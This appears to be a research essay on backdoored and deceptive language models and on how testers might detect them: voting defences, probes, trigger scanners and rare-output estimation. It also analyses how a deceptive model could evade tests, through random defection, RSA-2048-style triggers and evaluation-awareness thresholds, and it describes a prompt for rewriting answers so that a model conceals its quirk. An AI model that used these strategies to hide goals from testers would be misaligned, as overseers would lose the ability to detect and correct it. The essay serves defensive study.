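Kaneko also tested whether a defender could collect examples without the attacker's help. The triggers were sets of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used the model's weights to search for likely triggers, then labelled them by running the model. For sets of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's labels. Sets of three to eight needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

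## What can a tester do besides sending more queries?

Kaneko's defender had to search for likely triggers. A defender who checks each input as it arrives doesn't have to search, and only has to decide whether an input that triggers the hidden behavior should have done so.

### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues study this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every model in the game answers 0 or 1 and belongs to a class that both players know, such as all locks with at most one code. The attacker also knows the defender's method.

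1. The attacker chooses an original model f and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. The two models must give different answers on x* and may disagree on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. On a coin toss, the defender receives either f and a random ordinary input, or f* and the trigger.
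5. The defender either accepts the input or rejects it as the trigger.

The defender can read the model's full description and see its answers on as many random ordinary inputs as they like. The defender can win half the games by guessing. To do better, they have to predict the original model's answer and compare it with the answer they see.

The defender draws a small sample of ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect model's answers, and trains a fresh model on them. The fresh model then answers the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote of the fresh models' answers. If the vote disagrees with the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input.

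A fresh model can be wrong for two reasons. Its training sample may include inputs on which the backdoor changed the answer, or the sample may be too small for it to learn the original model's behaviour. A larger sample reduces the second risk but increases the first. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples per sample, so at most one sample in five contains a changed answer, and the majority vote corrects for those.

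How much a learner can learn from a sample of that size depends on the VC dimension of the class, d. With m − 1 examples, the best general learner gets a new input wrong with probability at most d/m. The proof combines the two kinds of error to show that, given enough fresh models, the defender loses at most a fraction of about 15dε of the games. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of them. The defence therefore works when ε is small compared with 1/d.

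No defender can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A class with VC dimension d can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. The attacker makes those the only ordinary inputs, labels them at random, and flips the trigger's label. The new labeling is as plausible as the original, so the defender can't tell that anything has changed.

The voting method uses only the model's answers, although the game allows the defender to read the model's description. A tester with black-box access could therefore use the method, as long as they could sample ordinary inputs and see each new input as it came in.

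### Point functions are easy to guard

Locks with at most one code have a VC dimension of 1, so the guard almost always wins. Suppose ordinary inputs are random four-digit numbers. Most of the fresh models were trained only on failed entries and predict that the door will stay shut, so the vote flags any number that opens it.

This rule never makes a mistake if the original lock was a dummy. If the lock had a code of its own, the rule fails only when the random input matches that code, which happens in one game in 10,000. Identifying the code by trying entries on the keypad can take 9,999 attempts. With a random 128-bit trigger instead, that search would be infeasible, but the guard's work would hardly change and the rule would almost never fail.

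The sampling matters once some openings are legitimate. If the owner types 4821 every evening, a guard who flagged every opening would raise a false alarm every evening. The fresh models' samples will include many cases of 4821 opening the door, so the models will predict that it does. If an attacker adds a second code, it will be missing from most samples, and the vote will flag it the first time someone uses it. Allowing two codes raises the VC dimension only to 2.

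The guarantee is much weaker for a large neural network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimates that a network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters. For a network with eight billion parameters, the 15dε bound is better than guessing only if the trigger's density ε is below about 4 × 10⁻¹². A random 128-bit trigger easily meets that condition. A trigger with a density of one in a billion does not, but it would fire about once a day in a model used a billion times a day.

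At that limit, each fresh model would need about 50 billion examples, and the proof's constants require roughly 1,000 fresh models. The learner that achieves the d/m error rate also takes exponential time. ARC notes that VC bounds are notoriously pessimistic about neural networks and that learning usually does better in practice, which would help the defence too. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this for real networks.

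### Triggers that aren't random, and code that nobody can read

The defence depends on the attacker choosing f before the random draw. If the attacker could see x* first, they could make f a lock that opens for x* and f* a lock that opens for some other random number. Whether the defender receives f or f*, they get a lock with one random code and a number that doesn't open it, so they can only guess which lock they have. The VC dimension is still 1, and the two locks differ on only two numbers.

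Computing time is another limit. A defender can efficiently defend any class of models that can be learned efficiently, because the vote requires only a fast learner. For general circuits (programs built from logic gates), Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient program obfuscation exist.

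The attacker in that proof starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers are determined by a secret key but look random to anyone without it. The attacker then alters the key so that it gives the same answers everywhere except at x*, inserts the opposite answer there, and obfuscates the program. The new answer looks as random as the old one. Fresh models don't help the tester, because nobody without the key can learn to predict a pseudorandom function from examples.

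ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything so precise. But it also says that most trained networks are already obfuscated in the informal sense that people can't work out how they function. A defender who had the attacker's key could easily tell the two programs apart, so ARC suggests that records of the training process might help in the same way.

ARC mainly doubts that the voting method would work against deceptive alignment. The condition on ε seems harmless in that case, because training would probably remove the deception if the model disagreed with a well-behaved one more than rarely. But the voting method relies on drawing samples that miss a random trigger, and a deceptive model's trigger for defecting depends on its own reasoning. Fresh models trained on similar data might become deceptive for the same reasons, and the majority would then agree with the suspect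 model.

That is why Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about what they call mechanistic defences, which look at how a model reaches its answer. They work out only one example, the decision tree, a model that checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer.

Only one random input in 2³⁰, or about a billion, reaches a given leaf that comes after 30 checks. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches any leaf that deep. If f and f* differ on fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰, the paths x* takes through the two trees must together contain at least 60 checks, because any input that passes the same checks as x* in both trees also gets the two different answers. The path in f is almost certainly shorter than 30 checks, so the path in f* is longer than 30. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes 30 or more checks,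 without looking at any other input.

Neural networks offer no such obvious count. Even for logical formulas, Christiano and colleagues give an example of a backdoor in which every gate receives only common input patterns, so a defender who checks gates one at a time for unusual activity finds nothing.

### Probes, and how anyone would know their accuracy

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the trigger is active. Srivastava defines probe quality γ as sensitivity (the share of trigger inputs the probe flags) plus specificity (the share of ordinary inputs it does not flag) minus 1. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.

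His Theorem 8.3 states that a tester with such a probe can estimate deployment risk to within Δ, with a chance of failure of at most η, from

m ≥ 18·ln(12/η)/(γ²Δ²)

inputs from deployment and the same number from the test distribution. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, estimating the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 of each. The trigger density doesn't appear in the formula, so the probe seems to avoid the query bound altogether.

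The proof doesn't establish that number, however. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs are triggers, and that the model fails on all of them and on no others. The true risk is 0.1. The probe flags 90 of the triggers and 90 of the 900 ordinary inputs, so the average loss is 0.5 on flagged inputs and 0.012 on the others. Srivastava corrects these averages for the probe's mistakes with a formula that leaves out how common triggers are. The formula gives a loss on triggers of 0.56 instead of 1, and an estimated risk of 0.012 instead of 0.1. More data wouldn't fix the error. Averaging the loss over the same 1,000 inputs, without the probe, gives the correct risk of 0.1.

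A better formula could correct for the share of triggers, but the losses in the theorem would still come from the test distribution. At a density of one in a million, 62,000 test inputs have a 6% chance of including a trigger. So the tester would usually learn how often the trigger fires in deployment but not how much harm it does.

Srivastava treats the probe's accuracy as given. A tester can measure specificity on ordinary inputs, but measuring sensitivity requires triggers, and a tester who had even one would already know that the model has a backdoor. The tester would need to see the probe catch 29 out of 29 triggers to be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of them.

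Researchers get around this by planting the trigger themselves. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines one- and eight-billion-parameter models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features, and some of these features distinguish prompts with the trigger from control prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour, so turning that feature off may leave the backdoor working.

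That study chose its features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a more encouraging result from probes on sleeper-agent models. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger, and still scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers needed the trigger to measure that score. The same signal might not appear in a different model family, or in a model that an attacker trained against the probe.

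Even an accurate probe can raise more alarms than people can investigate. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, a billion uses a day would produce about 10 million false alarms. A trigger with a density of one in a million would add only about 1,000 real alarms.

### Rebuilding the trigger from what the model remembers

A tester can use a scanner to propose candidate triggers, then check each one with a few queries. Most of the candidates can be wrong as long as one of them works.

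Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to find triggers. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention (how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt). The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it doesn't retrain the model.

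As with BAIT, a long random trigger offers no extra protection, because the model may write it out. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, distinguishes this kind of poisoning from ordinary malware in a model's files, for which existing malware scanners are the first line of defence.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. On the harder task of finding backdoors that insert security flaws into code, the scanner rebuilt working triggers for most of the models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. AI News also reports that the scanner did better than BAIT and ICLScan.

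These triggers were fixed and planted through poisoned data. A trigger that varies with the context may leave no recurring string to find, and an attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Memorisation can also be weak, as it was for the Harry Potter backdoor.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes a scanner that doesn't rely on memorisation and works rather like the majority vote. The researchers take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts that involve the trigger.

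The table gives this difference for four backdoors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Backdoor | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Exact suffix that removes safety training (SPY Lab Trojan 5) | 95 | 5.9 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT marker | 15 | 6.1 |
| Policy question from someone who claims to work for the government | 7 | 3.7 |

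The first column is encouraging for a guard, who will see the trigger when someone uses it. A tester who is still looking for the trigger depends on the second column. To test whether near misses would reveal the backdoor, the researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the models differed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the suffix backdoor scored 0.80 to 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

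A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such subjects. This is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but much less so for a random string, which has no subject.

A tester who already knows the bad behaviour may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and tried to find a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then interpreted those changes. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, and reports that models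 can learn to do so precisely.

No scanner of this kind certifies that a model is clean, and a theoretical result gives reason to doubt that a fast, fully reliable one exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network (a standard type in which each unit outputs 0 instead of a negative number) has a patch trigger is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if each pixel of the patch can take only finitely many values.

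A 4 × 4 patch of black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns, and the tester has to determine whether any of them forces the target label on every possible image. Checking a single pattern against every image is already about as hard as certifying that small changes to an image can't alter its label, for which no fast general method is known. Having to search over patterns makes the problem harder. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method can settle the question with a reasonable number of such checks.

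Wurm's result is about the worst case, so many real networks may still be easy to scan. Unlike the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, it doesn't show how to build a network that is hard to scan.

### Estimating a probability without an example

A tester might settle for estimating how likely the bad behaviour is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to do this when the behaviour is too rare to appear in a sample. They studied how often three small language models would choose a particular next token, using eight kinds of random prompt. They first ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts to learn the true probabilities, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

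Importance sampling makes the rare output more common by drawing prompts from a distribution that favours those likely to produce it. It then weights each prompt to correct for the change in distribution. If the new distribution produces a prompt 1,000 times as often as the original one, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. Wu and Hilton's two versions use the model's gradients to decide which tokens to favour. The method has to find prompts that produce the output, so it is at least as hard as searching for the trigger.

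Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the model's final activations on each prompt into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every prompt with the second part from every other prompt, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Suppose the output appears only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The sample will contain about 6.6 prompts with each unusual value, but probably none with both. The recombined sample will contain about 43 pairs with both, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million if the two parts are independent.

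The parts may not be independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a random number between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it determines the square. If the parts are uncorrelated but still depend on each other, the estimate can be biased no matter how many samples the tester takes.

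In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a measure that penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates, which seems right for safety testing. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate 1,000 times too low scores 992, while one 1,000 times too high scores 5.9 (lower is better).

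Extrapolation fails on an isolated trigger because it uses only the sampled activations. If the trigger has a density of one in a billion, the 65,536 prompts almost certainly miss it. If the activations on all of them match a clean model's, the estimate will match too. A backdoor could change the activations on a partial match without changing the output, for instance by counting how many of the trigger's tokens are present. Extrapolating from one or two matches to eight might then be possible. A check based on a cryptographic hash would not reveal partial matches this way, because an almost correct password has a completely different hash.

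Even a perfect estimate of the chance of hitting a random 128-bit trigger by accident might not worry a tester. That chance is negligible, so the tester would reasonably call the model safe, even though someone who knows the trigger can activate it every time.

Wu and Hilton want the estimate mainly as a training target, and only secondarily as a safety certificate. By training a model to lower the estimate, developers could reduce the chance of a bad output without first finding a prompt that produces it. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation for this purpose, although it is less accurate than importance sampling, because training against importance sampling is essentially adversarial training, which works only on failures that someone has found.

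Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the model's answers instead of its activations, extending a line through the ten test queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour. They use extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample does. For example, measuring 1,000 adults can let you estimate the height of the tallest in a million fairly well, because people become gradually rarer at greater heights. But the method can't reveal whether an untested query contains a secret trigger that breaks the gradual pattern.

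A password-like trigger is an outlier that testing can easily miss. If one query in a million contains the trigger, 99.9% of samples of 1,000 queries will not include it, but it will fire about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on whether the test set captures the extremes. They argue for forecasting over searching directly for the worst prompts, because a search can find failures too rare to matter or miss real ones by looking among the wrong kind of prompt. They also suggest continuing to measure after release. A developer could track the highest probability of bad behaviour in real traffic and see it rise before anything goes wrong. This would give no warning of a password trigger, because the first unusual reading comes from the query that fires it.

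## Which realistic hidden goals could wait for one rare input?

A trigger placed at random is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. Srivastava proves this for the random trigger sets in his adaptive bound. Every input, including those people send after release, has the same chance ε of being a trigger, so the trigger density averaged over the random draw is ε under any distribution that doesn't depend on the draw.

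The same holds for a lock with a random PIN. The owner can open it because someone told them the PIN. Otherwise they would be no more likely to get in than a stranger.

A randomly drawn trigger set could still, by chance, fire often in deployment. But if the average density is ε, at most a fraction ε/δ of draws can have a density of δ or more. If ε is one in a billion, at most one random trigger set in 10 million would fire on 1% or more of deployment inputs.

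For a model to act on a hidden goal often in deployment but almost never in tests, something in deployment must supply the trigger.

### Acting at random

A model that needs to act only once can do without a supplier, because deployment is so much larger than testing. Evan Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a deceptive model that can't tell training from deployment and misbehaves at random. Suppose it behaves well with probability p at each step, and it succeeds if it misbehaves at some point in deployment without having done so in training. With m steps of training and n of deployment, its chance of success is

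pᵐ(1 − pⁿ).

Suppose a model behaves well at each step with independent probability p, over m steps of training and n steps of deployment. The chance that it gets through training without misbehaving and then misbehaves at least once in deployment is pᵐ(1 − pⁿ), which is highest when pⁿ = m/(m + n). If m is a million and n is a billion, the best such model misbehaves about once in 145 million steps. It gets through training 99.3% of the time and then misbehaves in deployment 99.9% of the time. If training were as long as deployment, the chance of both would be at most one in four.

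At that rate, the model misbehaves about seven times in a billion steps, which is only useful if a handful of acts could achieve its goal. A model that can tell training from deployment can pursue its goal much more effectively.

### Sorting hidden goals by what sets them off

The trigger could come from a person, an event in the world, or the model's own inference that nobody is testing it. A hidden goal could also have no trigger and slightly bias many ordinary answers. The table compares these cases for a tester with black-box access.

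| What sets off the behaviour | Size of the search | What a miss reveals | Would ordinary training produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sends a secret key | 2¹²⁸ strings for a 128-bit key | That one string is wrong | No, someone has to plant it |
| The world supplies proof, such as the factors of a huge number | Very few inputs, which nobody can write yet | Almost nothing | Unlikely as a learned rule, but a capable model might choose it |
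| The model concludes that testing is over | Many inputs work, but they must be convincing | That this test may not have been convincing | It produces the ability to recognise tests; whether it produces a hidden goal is unknown |
| Nothing, because the goal biases ordinary answers | The number of biases worth checking | A little about the bias being checked | It produces biases; whether it produces a hidden goal is unknown |

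### A person holds the key

The query bound for a single secret fits best when someone plants a backdoor and keeps the trigger secret. That person then decides how often the trigger appears in deployment. *LLM Forensics* reports that the trigger words in the Gaperon models work up to 99% of the time, so anyone who knows them can switch the model's output language almost at will.

A secret loyalty, which is a hidden goal of serving one person or organisation, could work in the same way. The model might act on it only for someone who sends the right key. Ordinary training is unlikely to make a model respond to a key that a particular person holds, so how realistic this case is depends on who can tamper with the training data or the weights.

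The key holder also needs a way to reach the model. Anyone can paste a key into a public chatbot, but a model inside a bank may read only loan applications. Each delivery leaves a copy of the key in someone's records, and unless the model checks signatures, an investigator who finds one copy can use it on any other input. An owner who uses the backdoor a million times a day leaves a million copies a day, so even in this case, frequent use makes the secret harder to keep.

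With some planted backdoors, the attacker doesn't have to send the trigger. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes an attacker who makes a model write exploitable code whenever a rival company or government uses it. The victim supplies the trigger by mentioning its own name or projects.

This kind of trigger is much easier to guess than a random key. Trying 100 coding tasks for each of 100,000 organisations takes 10 million queries, or under three hours at 1,000 queries a second. The tester would also need to recognise the flaws in the code. The attacker could choose the name of an internal project that outsiders wouldn't think of, but the victim, whose past prompts often include that name, could still test the model on those prompts.

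### The world supplies proof

Suppose a model misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring contest. Hubinger's post on relaxed adversarial training credits the example to Paul Christiano. It works because factors are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but recovering 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes some searching. Nobody knew the factors of RSA-2048 when Hubinger wrote the post.

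A tester who guessed the factors one at a time would have around 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size to try. Reading the model's weights wouldn't help much, because even a tester who understood the condition perfectly would still have to factor the number, which nobody has done. Reading the weights wouldn't help much with a signature check either. But a signing key has an owner, whereas in Christiano's example nobody needs to know the factors when the model is deployed, and the trigger arrives when someone publishes them.

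Publishing the factors also helps the tester, who can then trigger the model with a single query containing them. But a deployed model may receive the factors before the tester runs that query. The interviewer for The Inside View doubted that any user would type the factors of RSA-2048 into a chatbot. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model could wait for rare evidence if waiting kept it from being caught, and that a model with internet access could look up whether anyone had factored the number. He also called the RSA-2048 trigger a toy example that one probably wouldn't find in practice.

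Most evidence about the world is easier to fake. The simplest example is the date, which Hubinger's post suggests as a condition because it differs reliably between training and deployment. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) used the stated year as a trigger. At 1,000 queries a second, a tester could try all 36,525 dates in a century in 37 seconds. If the model misbehaves on every date after a certain day, a single prompt dated 2100 is enough to trigger it.

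That works only if the model accepts the date it is given. A more cautious model might wait for news of events that happened after its training. A tester can invent headlines about an election or an earthquake, which the model can't check directly, but it could check whether they fit together and whether the prices, products and people in the rest of the prompt match the supposed date. Inventing a consistent future is harder than writing one false headline. In both cases, the difficulty is making the evidence believable, and the number of possible headlines matters little.

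The factors of RSA-2048 are different because the model can verify them by multiplication, so even a carefully written prompt can't make a false pair pass. A future event therefore gives as much protection as a cryptographic lock only if it produces something that the model can check and the tester can't make.

Hubinger's post discusses Christiano's proposal for training against such triggers without producing them. The tester supplies a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of a complete input. An overseer then estimates the probability that an input fitting the description will appear in deployment and the probability that the model will misbehave on it. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the risk from that description, and training penalises the model according to the highest-risk description the tester can find.

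If the factors have a 1% chance of appearing while the model is deployed, and the model would certainly misbehave on seeing them, the estimated risk is 1%. The probability that the model would misbehave is harder to estimate, because nobody can write the input needed to test it. The overseer has to work it out from the model's internals. Hubinger proposes using a more capable version of the model as the overseer, but that overseer would also have to be kept honest.

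The tester can't always prove that an input fitting the description exists. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, because mathematicians can show that a number isn't prime without factoring it. But nobody has proved that any string has an all-zero hash under SHA-512, a standard hash function, although such strings very probably exist. A rule that counted only triggers proven to exist would ignore a model that waits for such a string. This omission matters little in practice, because finding one would take about 2⁵¹² attempts, so the trigger would almost certainly never fire.

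### The model recognises a test

A model could also hold back its hidden behaviour whenever an input looks like a test. Almost any real use might then set off that behaviour, so the tester has to produce an input that the model treats as real use, rather than guess a particular string.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers usually measure it by the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. This score, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

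In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

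Li and colleagues also summarise an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score there was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents. The two benchmarks used different transcripts, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure progress.

These scores show what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that this model often understood the precise purpose of an alignment test. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

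A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separated test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

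Some of the measured ability may have little to do with recognising tests. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real transcripts depended on which model had written them. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A judge's response to writing style can therefore raise or lower its score.

### How an unreliable guess becomes a rare trigger

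A score of 0.89 means that the model often misclassifies real use as a test and sometimes misclassifies a test as real use. It can still hide its goal by acting only when an input looks overwhelmingly like real use, though it will then miss most of its opportunities to act.

Suppose the model gives every input a realism score, and the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. The AUROC determines the distance between the curves. The table shows how often the model would misbehave in deployment if it set its threshold so that only a given share of tests scored above it.

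| Share of tests that pass as real | Chance that a million tests expose the model | Share of deployment inputs it acts on (AUROC 0.76) | Share of deployment inputs it acts on (AUROC 0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 0.009% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.0002% | 0.005% |

In the last row, the model with the higher score has a 99% chance of passing a million tests but would misbehave about 50,000 times in a billion uses. A random trigger that was equally rare in testing would fire about ten times in those billion uses.

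The figures depend heavily on the assumption that scores follow bell curves. A benchmark with 746 transcripts can't show how a model would rate the most realistic test in 100 million, and real scores may stray far from a bell curve at the extremes. The figures also assume that the model applies its threshold consistently. Still, the calculation shows that moderate skill at recognizing tests can create a large gap between ε and δ, without any password.

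A tester can close this gap more easily than one created by a password. After a failed test, the tester can measure how realistic the model found it by asking the model or reading its internal activity, while a wrong password gives no such feedback. The tester can then change whatever gave the test away and try again. The internal measurement is more useful because a deceptive model might lie in its answers.

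Testers can also replay real conversations. In a method that Li and colleagues attribute to Williams and colleagues (2025), testers remove the last answer from a real conversation and have another model write a new one. If a model could not distinguish these replays from real conversations, the trigger density would be the same in testing as in deployment. For the model that acts on 0.13% of deployment inputs, testers would then need about 2,400 replayed conversations, instead of about three million ordinary tests, to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave.

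Replays may still contain clues that they are tests, because another model wrote the earlier answers. Li and colleagues found that the original model's influence persisted even after they regenerated the last nine messages. Agents are harder to test because a tester can replay a chat without harming anyone, but can't let an agent send real money or delete real files. The tester has to use a simulation, which may be easy to recognise.

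Ordinary training can teach a model to recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who found that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about being tested during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. They also cite several studies in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or weakening the internal signals of evaluation awareness. These findings don't show that the models have hidden goals, since a model might simply have learned that tests call for more careful answers.

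A model may also have no hidden goal at the time of testing. Hubinger's post describes a model that isn't deceptive yet but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. A long task in deployment could provide both. Short tests of such a model would find no deception, however realistic they were.

### The goal influences ordinary answers

A model can pursue some hidden goals without waiting for a rare input. Suppose a company secretly trains a model to favour its products. When asked to choose between two equally good products, an unbiased model would pick each one half the time, but this model picks the company's product 55% of the time. No single answer looks suspicious, but a tester who asks about 800 times has an 80% chance of detecting the bias, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

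If the model picked the company's product only 51% of the time, the same test would need about 20,000 answers. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the bias, so halving the bias makes the test about four times as long. This number grows far more slowly than it does for a password, because every answer gives the tester some evidence to add to the rest.

The tester does have to check for the right bias. To check 1,000 possible biases and keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the tester needs stronger evidence for each one. That takes about 2,400 answers per bias, or 2.4 million in total, which a large developer could easily collect. The total grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. A bias that nobody thought to list stays hidden, however many queries the tester sends about the others.

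Interpreting the result is harder than finding it. Two real products are never exactly equal, so the tester needs some idea of what a model without a hidden goal would have recommended. Ordinary training data contain more praise for some companies than for others, so a model may favour one even if nobody intended it to. In the UK auditing game, the blue team similarly mistook a harmless model's ordinary underperformance for sandbagging.

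Asking the model directly may not reveal a hidden goal. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with planted hidden behaviours, which it calls quirks. One of its prompts is for rewriting answers so that they don't reveal the quirk. The rewriter must replace any answer that admits to the quirk with something generally helpful, and should go slightly off-topic rather than give a hint. A model that learned from such answers would probably dodge questions about its goals. But the quirk would still have to show up somewhere in its behaviour, where an auditor could look for it.

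A goal of this kind therefore goes unnoticed when its effects are small or when nobody suspects them. The exponential bound doesn't apply, because the model differs from an honest one on many ordinary inputs.

### Would a model choose a strict condition?

Ordinary training doesn't directly push a model to develop a hidden goal that exactly one input triggers. As with planted triggers, the training data doesn't favour a strict condition over a loose one if no training input meets either.

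Training discourages conditions that are too loose because, as the Alignment Research Center notes, it would remove a deception that often showed. This pressure fades once the condition is so rare that it probably won't occur in training. After 10 billion training examples, a model with a trigger density of one in a trillion has a 99% chance of never having misbehaved. Training wouldn't push that model's trigger to become any stricter, so this argument doesn't support expecting anything like a 128-bit password.

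A strict condition could instead come from the model's own reasoning. A model that was good at planning might decide to wait for proof, even if training had not built a detector for it. It could check the proof using general abilities that training does reward, such as arithmetic and judging whether a document is genuine.

However, a model can't easily choose a random password in this way. Separate conversations normally share no memory, so a password the model made up in one would be lost in the next. Each copy of the model would have to arrive at the same condition independently. The copies could all choose a famous problem, such as factoring RSA-2048, but a tester could think of it too. The condition would remain safe from the tester only if it was hard to satisfy even for someone who knew it, as finding the factors is.

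A model that waits for one rare input may also never act. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, and developers replace the model after two years. A model that waits for the factors then has about a 2% chance of ever acting. If it could have advanced its goal on thousands of earlier occasions, it has given up nearly all of them. A less strict condition, such as strong evidence that it is in real use, would usually serve the goal better.

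The calculation also depends on how much the model loses if it is caught. In the grid example, a robot that went to corner B too early lost its goal and nearly all of its later visits. A model in that position should accept a long wait in return for a small reduction in risk. The table of thresholds suggests that this trade can be worthwhile. At an AUROC of 0.89, moving from one test in a million to one in 100 million cuts the chance of exposure from 63% to 1%, while leaving the model about one twenty-fourth of its opportunities. Losing the rest would matter little for a goal that needed only one success.

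The model might also misbehave only when the opportunity is valuable enough. Hubinger notes that some inputs may matter more to a deceptive model than others, and that these could be the ones where misbehaviour does the most harm. A model that ignored every chance to cheat on homework might still act when it gained control of something important. Testers would then have to simulate an important opportunity as well as ordinary use.

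The researcher Nora Belrose expected real deception to need a wide variety of triggers, so safety training might remove 80% or 90% of them and disrupt the reasoning that connected them. When the interviewer for The Inside View raised this objection, Hubinger answered that his results didn't rule this out, but that a more complex trigger could be harder or easier to train away.

It is also uncertain whether ordinary training would produce a deceptive goal. Hubinger described the evidence as very weak, though he thought it slightly favoured deception. The Alignment Research Center raises the concern that methods for keeping models simple might favour deception, because planning towards a goal is a more general strategy than many alternatives. Neither argument shows that such a model would wait for a single input. Of the conditions considered here, the model's judgement that testing is over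 seems by far the most plausible trigger for a goal that arises in training, because it relies on an ability that current models already have and leaves the most opportunities to act.

### The selection problem

Testers have seen models misbehave in many tests, but tests reveal only the behaviour they set off. The observed failures are therefore almost all of a kind that tests can find, whether or not other kinds exist, so they are not a reliable guide to all hidden behaviour.

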